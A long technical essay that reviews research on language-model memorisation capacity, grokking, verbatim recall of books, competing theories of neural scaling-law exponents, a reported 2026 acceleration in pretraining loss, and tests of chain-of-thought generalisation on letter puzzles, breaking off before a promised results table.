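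Morris and colleagues give the example of a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it can store 28.8 billion bits (3.6 gigabytes), or about one bit for every 520 training tokens.

To reproduce the corpus, the model would have to store only the unpredictable part of the text, because it can get the predictable part by generalising. Suppose that a perfect predictor would, on average, still be choosing between two equally likely next tokens. Each token then carries one bit, so the model would need to store 15 trillion bits, about 520 times its capacity. If we instead use the 7 terabytes that Morris and colleagues give as the size of the dataset, the ratio is nearly 2,000. The true gap is probably wider, because the model sees most of its pretraining text only a few times and uses part of its capacity for general patterns.

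A large pretrained model does not interpolate in the sense of fitting its training data exactly. Even with unlimited parameters, it could not reach a training loss of exactly zero, because some training texts begin identically and then differ.

Scaling up doesn't change this as long as the data grow too. Morris and colleagues note that current models train on at least 100 tokens per parameter. At one bit per token, each parameter would have to store 100 bits of text, but its capacity is only 3.6 bits. Similarly, Belkin and colleagues noted that a network might need about a billion parameters to fit ImageNet exactly. Many ImageNet models had fewer, so the old U-shaped curve described them better.

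This may be one reason why scaling studies of language models generally don't show double descent. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) gives another, compatible reason, which is that common training practices such as early stopping remove the peak.

With enough passes over the data, however, the same model could fit nearly all of it during fine-tuning, the later stage of training on smaller and more specialised datasets. For example, ten million tokens at two bits each come to 20 million bits, which is less than a thousandth of the model's capacity.

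### Why larger models learn rarer tasks

A bigger model that still can't store its corpus can use its extra parameters to reach a lower loss. In the Chinchilla law, unlimited data would remove the term $B/D^\beta$ but leave $A/N^\alpha$, so if the law holds that far, a small model never catches up with a sufficiently large one. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) found in *Why Larger Models Learn More* that the small model mainly misses the rare and complicated parts of the data.

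They began with a simple network trained on 32 regression tasks, some much more frequent than others. Each task depends on many features, and a network of width $N$ has room for $N$ of them. The team proved that the best network keeps the features with the highest utility,

$$u_{k,j} = \pi_k \lambda_{k,j}$$

where $\pi_k$ is the frequency of task $k$ and $\lambda_{k,j}$ is the importance of feature $j$ to that task. Suppose there are two tasks, with frequencies of 95% and 5%, and each has features of importance 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The common task's first four features have utilities of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11 and 0.06, and the rare task's first feature has 0.05. A network of width four therefore learns nothing about the rare task, although it could learn that task well if trained on it alone. The rare task gets the fifth place.

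Besides having enough capacity, a network must retain what it learns about a rare task until the next example of that task. Each training step changes the parameters to reduce the current error. In a narrow network, errors on the common tasks are still large, so they cause large updates that overwrite what the network has just learned about a rare task. In a wide network, the common tasks are nearly solved, so their updates are small and overwrite less.

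To test this, the team withheld a rare task for a fixed number of steps (1,280 in one case), then supplied all the missed examples in a single batch so that the task's overall frequency stayed the same. Narrow networks forgot what they learned from each batch before the next one, while wide networks retained enough to keep improving.

The same pattern appeared in real language models. Huang and colleagues trained versions of OLMo, an open model, with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens. They mixed two artificial tasks on pairs of arbitrary tokens into the text: comparison by a hidden order, and modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock). They used half of the 10,000 possible pairs for training and the other half for testing. The training examples appeared at frequencies from about 1,000 per batch to one every ten batches. Larger models learned the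 tasks at lower frequencies, and they also got the test pairs right, so they had learned more than the training pairs. Models learned less well from 100 examples every 100 batches than from one per batch, which suggests that rare tasks were harder to learn partly because the models forgot them between exposures.

They also measured how much ordinary text disturbed the neurons most involved in the comparison task, using the cosine similarity between the updates from ordinary text and the direction that improves the task. Cosine similarity is 0 when two directions are unrelated and 1 when they are the same. It was 0.10 in the model with 20 million parameters, with a spread of 0.09, and almost exactly zero in the model with a billion parameters, with a spread of 0.02.

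I would not apply these results to the largest models of 2026, because the experiments used models of up to 4 billion parameters and covered two artificial tasks.

Huang and colleagues also see their account as complementing others, such as the explanation that larger networks can represent a wider range of functions. A practical consequence of their account is that making a task more frequent in the training data may be cheaper than making the model bigger.

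### Grokking

In the OLMo experiment, the larger models learned modular addition in an unusual way when it was frequent enough. They fitted the training pairs first and got the test pairs right only much later. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking. (Morris and colleagues use the word more loosely, for the point at which a growing dataset fills a model's capacity and generalisation begins.)

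Grokking is when a model memorises its training set and generalises only much later. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, found that being big enough to memorise the training set is not sufficient for a model to grok. They trained two-layer transformers on division modulo a prime $p$. With $p = 7$, for example, 3 divided by 5 is 2, because 5 times 2 is 10, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7. The models saw half of all possible questions and had to answer the rest. On random labels, they stored about 0.785 bits per parameter. For $p = 113$, memorising the training answers would take about 43,300 bits, so at that rate a model should need about 55,000 parameters. But models well above this size still generalised without any delay.

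Song and Ye explain this as a race. They measured how long each model took to generalise on the division task, and how long it took to memorise random answers with the same amount of information. Memorisation time depended mainly on $f$, the fraction of the model's capacity that the data would fill:

$$T_{\text{mem}} \approx 12.07\, e^{11.1 f}$$

Data that fill half of a model's capacity take about 3,100 passes to memorise, and data that fill a tenth take 37. Larger models both memorise and generalise sooner, but memorisation time falls faster with size. The smallest models do neither, somewhat larger ones generalise before they can memorise, and still larger ones memorise first and generalise later, which is called grokking. A large model that groks may therefore still generalise earlier than a smaller model that never grokked.

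Song and Ye used the size at which the two times were equal to predict the size at which grokking would begin. Across ten primes, the predicted and actual sizes fell in almost the same order (a rank correlation of 0.988), but grokking typically began 32% below the predicted size, and this gap changed with the training settings. The fitted formulas also implied that no model would grok consistently for primes above about 168. Song and Ye found five cases of consistent grokking above that limit, at 173, 181 and 191, but none at 193, 197 or 199.

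These models trained on a small dataset hundreds or thousands of times, which is very different from pretraining. The OLMo result shows how similar repetition can occur within pretraining. Over 50,000 batches of 1,000 examples, a model trains on each of the 5,000 training pairs about 10,000 times. It can fit that small part of its data exactly, and later generalise from it, without fitting the whole corpus.

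### Passages that models can recite

Language models reproduce some of their training text word for word. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) reports that 1.21% of passages from *The Great Gatsby* can be extracted verbatim from Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, 2.46% with 13 billion and 20.91% with 70 billion. Later models can reproduce more. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) found ten times as much memorisation of some books in Llama 3 and its successors as its worst-case estimates had allowed for, and reconstructed a highly memorised book from a single opening prompt.

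This is consistent with the capacity limit, which applies to the total a model stores and not to any one text. At three bits per token, a book of 100,000 tokens takes 300,000 bits. The 8-billion-parameter model could hold about 96,000 such books if it stored nothing else. Together they would contain 9.6 billion tokens, about 0.06% of the 15 trillion.

Whether a model stores a passage depends heavily on how often the passage appears in its training data. Famous books appear on the web many times, whole or in quotation, and verbatim recall rises with the number of copies as well as with model size. Models memorise *The Great Gatsby* much better than Virginia Woolf's *Orlando*, and even the 70-billion-parameter model had stored very little of *Orlando*. Models can also memorise unusual text without repetition. When Morris and colleagues trained a small model on English passages without duplicates,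 the most memorised ones tended to contain rare words, and 17 of the top 20 included text in other languages. The model could reproduce one Japanese passage when given only its first token.

Larger models also need fewer exposures to memorise a sequence. Nguyen and colleagues trained models on 100,000 random sequences of 100 bits and then replaced them all with new ones. Accuracy fell to chance but recovered much faster than it had risen the first time, so the models had learned something reusable about how to memorise. The largest one-layer model, with 57 million parameters, memorised some of the new sequences after seeing them once.

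A model can recite a passage without having stored it. Morris and colleagues gave their models the first 32 tokens of a passage and checked whether the models completed the rest exactly. With small training sets, the models completed every training passage. With large ones, the success rate fell but stayed above zero, ending up almost the same as for passages the models had never seen. The remaining successes came from text that a good predictor could complete without having seen it.

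## Why does error between training examples shrink with scale?

Language models can recite some passages, but most other text they predict only resembles their training examples. Their loss on such text falls along a power law as models and datasets grow. The simplest explanation is geometric. More examples give each new input closer neighbours, and more parameters let the model treat smaller regions separately. This explanation takes the loose sense of interpolation literally, and it predicts the power law's exponent. The predicted exponent fits artificial data well but language poorly, and quite different explanations also produce a power law for language.

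### From spacing to an exponent

Suppose that $n$ training inputs lie evenly over a data manifold of intrinsic dimension $d$. Each has about $1/n$ of the manifold to itself. A region of width $s$ has a volume proportional to $s^d$, so $s^d \sim 1/n$, and the spacing is

$$s \sim n^{-1/d}$$

If a hundred points are spread evenly over a unit square, neighboring points are about 0.1 apart. In a ten-dimensional unit cube, the spacing would be about 0.63, and reducing it to 0.1 would take ten billion points.

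Now predict the value at a new input by copying the nearest training example. If the target function has Lipschitz constant $\lambda$, it can't change by more than $\lambda s$ over a distance $s$. The squared error is then at most $\lambda^2 s^2$, which shrinks as

$$s^2 \sim n^{-2/d}$$

Fitting a flat piece through several neighbours does better than copying one of them. Close to a point $x$, a smooth function behaves like

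$$f(x+h) = f(x) + f'(x)\,h + \tfrac{1}{2} f''(x)\,h^2 + \dots$$

The flat piece takes care of the first two terms. What remains is of order $s^2$, so the squared error is of order

$$s^4 \sim n^{-4/d}$$

For example, if points on the curve $x^2$ are spaced 0.1 apart in $x$, the straight line between two neighbours misses the curve by at most 0.0025. Doubling the number of points reduces this maximum to 0.000625, a quarter as much, so the squared error falls to a sixteenth. This matches the $n^{-4}$ rate expected in one dimension.

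To halve the error, one has to multiply the number of points by $2^{d/2}$ when copying and by $2^{d/4}$ when fitting flat pieces:

| Intrinsic dimension | Copying the nearest example | Fitting flat pieces |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 16 times as many points | 4 times |
| 40 | about a million times | about a thousand times |

*A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) applies this argument to parameters instead of examples. Many networks are built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, so they compute functions made of flat pieces. A network with $N$ parameters can adjust only about $N$ pieces independently, even if its function has many more. With unlimited data, $N$ therefore replaces $n$, and the predicted exponent is $\alpha \approx 4/d$.

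Language models minimise cross-entropy instead of squared error, but the exponent stays the same, because near its minimum the cross-entropy grows with the square of the error in the probabilities. If a token's true probability is 50%, predicting 60% raises the cross-entropy by 0.0204 above its minimum (using natural logarithms), and predicting 55% raises it by 0.0050, about a quarter as much.

All of this assumes a smooth target. If the answer jumps at a boundary, blending neighbours produces errors in every region the boundary crosses. A smooth boundary crosses a share of the regions proportional to $s$, so the error falls only as $n^{-1/d}$. A boundary with box-counting dimension $b$ crosses a share proportional to $s^{d-b}$. At $d = 8$, halving the error takes 256 times as many points for a smooth boundary, where $b = 7$, and about 65,000 times as many for a fractal one with $b = 7.5$.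 A fractal boundary would therefore slow improvement, but so would a smooth function on a high-dimensional manifold, so a scaling exponent is not enough to determine a boundary's shape.

### Tests where the dimension is known

Sharma and Kaplan controlled the dimension by generating data with a "teacher", a network with random weights whose output depended on 2 to 19 input numbers. They trained "student" networks of many sizes to imitate the teacher, with fresh data at every step, and fitted $\alpha$ to the students' losses.

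They also needed to measure $d$ separately, because the theory could fit any exponent if $d$ were chosen freely. They estimated it from the students' last hidden layer by comparing each point's distances $r_1$ and $r_2$ to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. On a $d$-dimensional surface, the share of points for which $r_2/r_1$ exceeds $\mu$ is $\mu^{-d}$. The second neighbour is therefore at least twice as far away as the first for a quarter of points in two dimensions, but for fewer than one in a thousand in ten dimensions.

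The measured dimension was almost exactly $4/\alpha$. The factor of 4 is specific to squared error. For an error measure $|y - y^*|^p$, the theory gives $\alpha = 2p/d$, where $d$ is the dimension. Students of a teacher with a dimension of about 7 followed that formula when the loss was changed.

The theory gives only a lower limit, $\alpha \geq 4/d$, because a function with a simple structure may be easier to approximate than its dimension suggests. Sharma and Kaplan showed this by adding together the outputs of separate teachers, each with its own three inputs. The measured dimension of the data was the sum of the teachers' input dimensions, but $4/\alpha$ stayed near 3. The students had evidently learned each teacher's function separately, so they didn't have to cover the combined space. This exception probably matters for language, where grammar, arithmetic and the names of capital cities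 can vary more or less independently.

In *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021) extended the theory to the amount of data and found that the exponent depends on whether one adds the scarce resource or the plentiful one. When data are scarce and the model is large, adding data brings the examples closer together. When the model is small and data are abundant, adding parameters divides the manifold more finely. They call both cases resolution-limited, and in both the exponent depends on $d$.

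Loss follows a different law when either the model or the dataset is small and fixed while the other grows. As a small model trains on more data, its loss approaches the best that a model of that size can do. The remaining gap comes from chance variation in the sample, like the error in an average, and it shrinks as $1/D$, where $D$ is the number of examples. Similarly, as a large network is widened on a fixed small dataset, the gap between its loss and that of an infinitely wide network shrinks as one over the width. In these variance-limited cases the exponent is 1 whatever the dimension of the data. Bahri and colleagues confirmed this for a range of image datasets and network designs, using models with around a thousand parameters for the data law and around a hundred training examples for the width law.

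They showed interpolation most clearly with a teacher that had four inputs. Along a straight line between two training points, they plotted the outputs of the teacher and of students trained on datasets of different sizes. All the students roughly matched the teacher at the two ends, but only those trained on more data also matched it in between. Across teachers of different dimensions, the exponent for data again matched $4/d$.

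The match was weaker for natural images. Sharma and Kaplan found that $4/\alpha$ agreed well with the dimension for a small network on CIFAR-10, but the power laws were less clean on MNIST and two other collections. Bahri and colleagues also describe the relationship as less clear on standard image datasets than for teachers and students. They found that merging the classes of CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with a hundred classes, into broader categories did not change the exponent, while adding random noise to CIFAR-10 images did. Both results would be expected if the exponent depends mainly on the inputs and not on the labels.

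### Does it fit language models?

By 2020, researchers had measured the exponent for parameters in language models at about 0.076, which would require a dimension of $4/0.076$, or about 53. Sharma and Kaplan ran 10,000 text sequences through the smallest GPT-2 model, with 117 million parameters, and measured the dimension of the vectors at the last token as more than 90. Their method was reliable only up to about 20 dimensions and usually gave too low a figure above that, so the true value may be higher.

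A dimension of 90 satisfies the inequality, but so would any dimension above 53, and Sharma and Kaplan say they had hoped for equality. The output of the first attention layer had a dimension of 50 to 80, close to the prediction. They did not count this as support, because only the last layer contains all the information the model uses to predict the next token.

The gap looks worse when the floor on the loss is included. The theory concerns the part of the loss above the floor, but the exponent of 0.076 comes from a fit with no floor. The Chinchilla fit includes a floor and gives an exponent of 0.34 for parameters, which implies a dimension of $4/0.34$, or about 12. The measured dimension is above 90, at least seven times too large for the theory.

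It's also doubtful that text has a single dimension. When Sharma and Kaplan took their vectors from 1,024 tokens of one continuous passage instead of from separate texts, the measured dimension fell to about 7. Robinson and colleagues' evidence against a smooth surface of token embeddings also suggests this, though it concerns the network's input and not its last layer.

Language models also do not meet the conditions of the theorem on data. Bahri and colleagues prove it for models that fit every training example exactly, which a large pretrained model lacks the capacity to do. The version for parameters does not require an exact fit, but it assumes practically unlimited data, whereas developers usually increase data and parameters together.

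The theory does explain why the power law lasts so long. Halving the width of the regions takes $2^d$ times as many parameters, so if $d$ is large, a model can grow enormously before the problem changes. Researchers had followed the law for language models over at least a 100,000-fold range of model sizes. With $d = 53$, a 100,000-fold increase in parameters makes the regions only 20% narrower.

### Skills learned in order of frequency

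In the geometric account, a larger model gets slightly better everywhere. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes instead that knowledge comes in discrete chunks called quanta. A quantum could be a fact, a rule of grammar or a method of adding numbers. A network either has a given quantum or doesn't, and larger networks have more quanta. According to *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023), the quantization model also assumes that networks learn the most useful quanta first, and that how often a quantum is used falls as a power law in its rank in usefulness.

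The power law in the loss follows in a few lines. Let the $k$-th most common skill have a frequency proportional to $k^{-(1+a)}$, and let a missing skill cost the same amount each time the text calls for it. A model that has learned the first $K$ skills still pays for all the others, so its loss above the floor is

$$\sum_{k > K} k^{-(1+a)} \approx \frac{K^{-a}}{a}$$

up to a constant factor. If the number of skills a model can hold is proportional to its parameters, the exponent for parameters is $a$. Learning from limited data is harder. A skill must come up some minimum number of times in training, so the rarest skill that a model can learn from $D$ tokens satisfies $D K^{-(1+a)} \approx \text{constant}$. This gives $K \propto D^{1/(1+a)}$ and an exponent for data of

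$$\frac{a}{1+a}$$

Nothing here depends on the distance between examples. A thousand passages about French grammar don't bring a model any closer to adding numbers.

The quanta account matches the Chinchilla fit fairly well. An exponent of 0.34 for parameters implies $0.34/1.34$, or about 0.25, for data, and the fitted value was 0.28. But the formula always makes the exponent for data smaller than the one for parameters, and Sharma and Kaplan note that it was slightly larger in nearly all the studies available in 2020. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) similarly finds that the quanta account predicts the exponent for parameters accurately but usually underestimates the one for training steps. That paper's "Domino" model, in which a network learns skills strictly in sequence, makes the two exponents equal and seems to agree better with published results. However, if the frequency of skills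 falls exactly as $1/k$, both it and the quanta account predict no improvement with size.

Michaud and colleagues confirmed their predictions on toy datasets built from separate skills. Real text isn't labelled by skill, so they grouped language models' predictions by their gradients, the directions in which training on each prediction would change the parameters. The frequencies of the groups roughly followed a power law with about the right exponent, but Michaud and colleagues call this result tentative. Huang and colleagues' experiments with OLMo are better evidence for the predicted order of learning, because they controlled how often a task appeared and found that larger models learned rarer tasks. The experiments don't show that most of what a language model knows comes in discrete pieces.

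The average loss can't show whether individual predictions improve gradually or in jumps, because thousands of sudden improvements at different model sizes add up to a smooth curve. Finding out would require tracking individual predictions as models grow. Some could improve gradually and others in jumps. A model may also suddenly learn a rough method for a task and then refine it gradually as scale increases further, in which case both accounts are partly right.

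### A data distribution made of fractal clusters

Percolation theory offers a way to combine the two. It describes the clusters that form when one fills the sites of a grid at random. At low densities all the clusters are small, and at high densities a single cluster spans the grid. At the threshold between these densities, clusters of every size occur, the number of clusters of each size follows a power law, and the large clusters are fractal.

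In the learning model based on this idea, each site is a possible input, and two neighbouring inputs belong to the same cluster if the same rule gives the right answer for both. Each cluster acts like a skill, and the power law in cluster sizes makes some skills much more common than others. The network also has to resolve each cluster's shape, as it would a data manifold's. A cluster at the threshold has a fractal dimension of 4 in any grid of sufficiently high dimension.

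With $d = 4$, the geometric formulas give an exponent of $2/4 = 0.5$ for copying the nearest example and $4/4 = 1$ for a network that fits flat pieces, which correspond to slopes of −0.5 and −1 on a log-log plot. Simulations of a single cluster gave a slope of −0.49 for copying, and changing the number of surrounding dimensions made no difference. So the argument about spacing works for a fractal set of points as well as for a smooth surface, with the fractal dimension in place of the intrinsic one.

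Despite extensive tuning, neural networks produced slopes of about −0.7 in one attempt and −0.5 in another, shallower than the predicted −1. More strongly curved target functions did produce a slope of −1, but only while the scale grew by a factor of two in one case and ten in another. Imperfect training is the likelier cause of the shallow slopes, because a target that is too simple should make the slope steeper than −1. That possibility is a problem for the geometric account, because if real networks often fail to reach the accuracy that their data and size allow, the measured exponent reflects the training method as well as the geometry.

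In this model, the fractal is the set of inputs. The rule that assigns answers to them can be smooth, and in these simulations the targets for copying were linear.

### Power laws in the text itself

The quanta account and the percolation model both assume a power law in the data and derive one for the loss. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) measures two power laws in real text and uses them to predict the loss exponent without fitting any parameters.

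Their argument is about how far back a model can usefully look. The statistical link between two tokens weakens as the distance $m$ between them grows, roughly as $m^{-\beta}$. In a sample of $D$ tokens, chance coincidences produce noise of size $D^{-1/2}$, which hides any weaker link. The longest distance at which a link stands out from the noise, $m^*$, is where the two are equal:

$$(m^*)^{-\beta} \sim D^{-1/2} \quad\Rightarrow\quad m^* \sim D^{1/(2\beta)}$$

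Longer contexts make the next token easier to predict. If $H_m$ is the uncertainty that remains after seeing the last $m$ tokens, and $H_\infty$ is its limit for very long contexts, then $H_m - H_\infty \sim m^{-\gamma}$. A model that makes good use of everything up to $m^*$, and nothing beyond, has a loss above the floor of about

$$(m^*)^{-\gamma} \sim D^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}$$

For TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the team measured $\gamma = 0.325$ and $\beta = 0.88$, which gives an exponent of 0.185. For a collection of Wikipedia articles, they measured $\gamma = 0.265$ and $\beta = 0.94$, which gives 0.141. In both cases, doubling the data extends the useful context by nearly half. Halving the excess loss takes about 42 times as much data for TinyStories and 136 times as much for Wikipedia.

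The team then trained transformers from scratch on samples of different sizes. The exponents agreed with the predictions within their margins of error, over most of the range for the stories and all of it for Wikipedia. In a stricter test, the team plotted a separate learning curve for each context length (one token, two tokens, and so on). The curves fell onto a single line after rescaling by the measured $\beta$ and $\gamma$.

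Of these theories, only this one has correctly predicted an exponent for natural language from separate measurements, but it did so over a short range. Even with the largest samples, the useful context was a few tens of tokens, whereas current models train on trillions of tokens and accept contexts of more than 100,000. On Wikipedia, the links between tokens followed one power law up to about 32 tokens and a different one beyond that, and the team used the first. A much larger model might therefore have a different exponent on the same text.

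The theory of Cagnetta and colleagues assumes that once a link stands out from the noise, the model learns to use it quickly. They expect this assumption to fail for shallow networks and for methods that look up matching strings of words, because the number of possible contexts grows so fast with length that close matches become rare. On this view, a transformer's loss falls as fast as it does because the network does more than blend nearby examples, so it is not limited by its distance from them.

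*From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) starts from Zipf's law, which says that a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its frequency rank. New words therefore keep appearing as a text gets longer, and the number of distinct words grows as a power of the text's length, which is Heaps' law. If the information in the text also grows as a power of its length, as Hilberg's hypothesis proposes, a model with limited data or parameters always misses some of that information, and the missing part shrinks as a power law as data or parameters increase. The paper states the assumptions behind each step. Cagnetta and colleagues object that its example is highly stylised and may not capture the long-range links in real language.

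Power-law improvement may not require a power law in the data. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* reports it in models trained on random walks over graphs, where the data had no explicit power law. So finding a power law in text does not establish that it causes the one in the loss. The numerical match for two different collections of text is better evidence.

Language is also fractal in a more direct sense. In *Fractal Patterns May Illuminate the Success of Next-Token Prediction* (2024), Alabdulmohsin, Tran and Dehghani used language models to calculate how surprising each token of a text was, given the text before it. The fluctuations in surprise looked statistically similar over short and long stretches. Their Hurst exponent, which measures long-range dependence, was about 0.70; it would be 0.5 if the values were independent. A surprising stretch of text therefore tends to be followed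 by more surprises, even at a distance. In *A Tale of Two Structures* (2025), Alabdulmohsin and Steiner found that the fractal measures stay within a narrow range for human writing but vary widely for text generated by models.

These measurements describe a sequence of numbers along a text, not a decision boundary. A model with completely smooth boundaries could produce or predict such a sequence, so the measurements are not evidence that language models have fractal boundaries.

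### Did the exponent change in 2026?

If the exponent depends only on the data, engineers cannot improve it by designing a better network. They can only lower the constant in front of the power law or move further along the curve. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, raises the question of whether that is still true. It gives the loss of the company's models after pretraining, measured on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code kept out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and recent models are below 0.8.

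In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for 13 models, excluding an internal model from the fit. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026), a Swedish news report, puts the ratio between four and ten, depending on the fit. In December, Jared Kaplan, co-author of the manifold theory and now chief science officer of Anthropic, published his company's own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). The loss falls there too, and Techkoll reports that METR sees a similar but less distinct acceleration in it.

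These are changes over time, whereas a scaling law relates loss to parameters, data or computation. The connection is

$$\frac{d}{dt}(L - L_\infty) = -\alpha\, g\,(L - L_\infty)$$

where $g$ is the growth rate of the logarithm of effective scale, meaning scale after allowing for more efficient methods. If $\alpha$ and $g$ stay constant, the yearly improvement gets smaller as the loss approaches its floor. For the loss to fall 7.1 times as fast with the same $\alpha$, $g$ must be at least 7.1 times as large.

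Whether that is plausible depends on how fast effective scale was growing before. If it had been quadrupling every year, it would now have to grow about 19,000-fold a year, and a change in the exponent would be hard to avoid. If it had been growing by half each year, 18-fold growth a year would be enough.

The slower starting point seems more likely, and catching up from it would not require a new exponent. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* points out that the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, when most progress came from training after pretraining. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and used spare computing power. OpenAI similarly attributes the acceleration mostly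 to long-term research and investment in computing, and to a lesser extent to automation.

Part of the change in slope may also be an artefact. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens with GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether the published figures correct for this. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the switch could have made progress before 2026 look slower than it was. Ord also suspects that the shape of the curve comes from the measurement, although *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* expresses doubt about this.

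Even a real change in the exponent would not refute a theory that ties it to the data, because developers keep changing their training data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on every combination of public datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. They measured efficiency by scores on fairly easy benchmarks rather than by loss, and their largest training runs were tiny by 2026 standards.

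A new design that gives a steeper scaling curve on the same data would count against the theory. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, discusses improvements whose benefit grows with computation. His hypothetical example saves a factor of 1.1 in a run of $10^{20}$ operations and a factor of 4 in a run of $10^{25}$. If the saving grew as a power law between those sizes, the exponent for computation would rise by about 11%. Sharma and Kaplan could reply that the new design had learned a data manifold of lower dimension, which their theory allows. But the exponent would then depend on the network as well as the text, and researchers would have to measure the dimension again for each design.

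It's unclear from OpenAI's 13 points whether the curve became steeper or the models moved faster along the old one, because OpenAI changed the size, data and design of its models together. The floor is also unknown, and the estimated increase in scale depends heavily on it. With an exponent of 0.1, going from GPT-4's 0.91 to the 0.76 of a recent model takes about 6 times the effective scale if the floor is zero, and about 750 times if it is 0.6. To find out whether the exponent has changed, a laboratory would have to train small and large models with both its old and new methods, on the same data, and compare the two slopes.

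## How far from their training data do language models still work?

Researchers usually measure scaling laws on new text from the same sources as the training text, so a falling loss doesn't show how well a model works on anything else. To test the direct-fit account, researchers need to know how the test data differ from the training data, but outsiders rarely know what a large model's training data contained. The cleanest experiments therefore use artificial tasks for which the researchers create all the examples themselves.

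### Letter puzzles

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, trained models from scratch on puzzles about strings of letters. The operation F1 moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, and F2 moves the first letter to the end. Each puzzle applies two operations in turn, and the model writes the intermediate string before its answer, which is called chain of thought. Given APPL, F1 and F2, it should write NCCY and then answer CCYN.

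| Difference between training and test | Fully correct |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| New pair of familiar operations | 0.01% |
| One operation never seen in training | 0% |
| Both operations never seen in training | 0% |
| Strings of 2, 3, 5 or 6 letters after training on 4 | 0% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is a "brittle mirage" outside the training distribution. The two rows with unseen operations don't support this. The model receives only the label F1, and if that label never appeared in training, the model has no way to work out what it means, so a perfect reasoner would also score zero.

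The new pair is a fairer test. The models trained on F1-F1, F1-F2 and F2-F1, then had to solve F2-F2. They wrote the intermediate string correctly every time but nearly always gave the wrong answer, which the team attributes to copying the most similar training puzzle. But there are only four possible pairs, and a model can fit the three training pairs perfectly by treating each as a separate task, so nothing in the training data favours learning the second step on its own.

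Models trained only on F1-F2 reached the right answer to every F2-F1 puzzle, but with the wrong intermediate string. They had carried out the operations in the training order, which gives the same final answer here. Again, training on only one pair of labels does not require a model to use the labels. With a third operation that reverses the string, the order does matter, and accuracy fell to zero.

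The failures on length look similar. Models trained on four-letter strings added or dropped letters so that their reasoning came out at the usual length, and they did better when the training text varied in length. Adding about 1.5 examples of the new task for every 10,000 was generally enough for the models to learn an unfamiliar combination, so they probably already had most of what they needed to combine familiar operations in new pairs.

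The paper also proves a limit on the loss under a distribution shift:

$$R_{\text{test}} \le R_{\text{train}} + 2B\,\Delta + \text{sampling error}$$

$B$ is the largest possible loss, and $\Delta$ is the largest difference between any event's probabilities under the training and test distributions. If the test puzzles never occur in training, $\Delta = 1$, and the formula's upper bound on the loss is at least $2B$, twice the largest possible loss. The bound therefore rules out neither perfect answers nor total failure, so only the experiments support the claim of a collapse.

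### Do toy models represent large ones?

Results from models trained only on letter puzzles may not apply to models trained on trillions of tokens of varied text. Zhao and colleagues tried to address this concern in two ways. They varied the size of their own models from 62,000 to 3 billion parameters and found the same failures at every size, although larger models learned faster from added examples. They also fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 on the puzzles. On a new pairing of familiar operations, Llama 3 got 8.5% right and Qwen3 got 0.01%.

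After fine-tuning on two-step puzzles, Llama 3 and Qwen3 both scored 0% on one-step puzzles and at most 0.26% on three-step ones. Adding random noise to the question at a level of 5% reduced accuracy from 100% to 32% for Llama 3 and to 10% for Qwen3. Some of that loss may be unavoidable, because one kind of noise deletes a letter, and nobody can work out the answer for APPL from APL.

The one-step result suggests that these tests measure habits learned in fine-tuning more than ability. A model that can do two operations in a row can presumably do one, but fine-tuning had taught it that every puzzle has two steps. The experiments used large models but kept the narrow training, so they don't show what a frontier model would do if someone explained F1 and F2 to it in words.

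### Longer chains of familiar steps

A theory from November 2026 identifies conditions under which chain of thought should carry over to new tasks. Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, treat a chain as one predictor applied again and again. If a model gets each step wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$, the chance of an error anywhere in $T$ steps is at most $T\varepsilon$. Their theorem is a version of this for the loss:

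$$R_{\text{chain}} \le \frac{Bk}{\log 2}\sum_{i=1}^{T} R_i$$

Here $R_i$ is the average loss on step $i$, $k$ is the number of tokens in each step and $B$ is the largest possible loss per token. The training data doesn't need to contain any complete chains of the new kind. The extra loss from having only $n$ training examples per step grows more slowly than the number of steps $T$, as $\sqrt{T/n}$, because every example trains the same predictor.

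The theorem assumes that each step resembles steps in the training data, though the whole chain need not, and that the text so far contains everything the next step needs. If the steps differ from those in the training data, the bound gains another term for each step. The theory leaves out reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its answers.

To test it, the team fine-tuned Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters on five operations, such as reversing or rotating a string of symbols. The table gives accuracy by the number of steps in the test:

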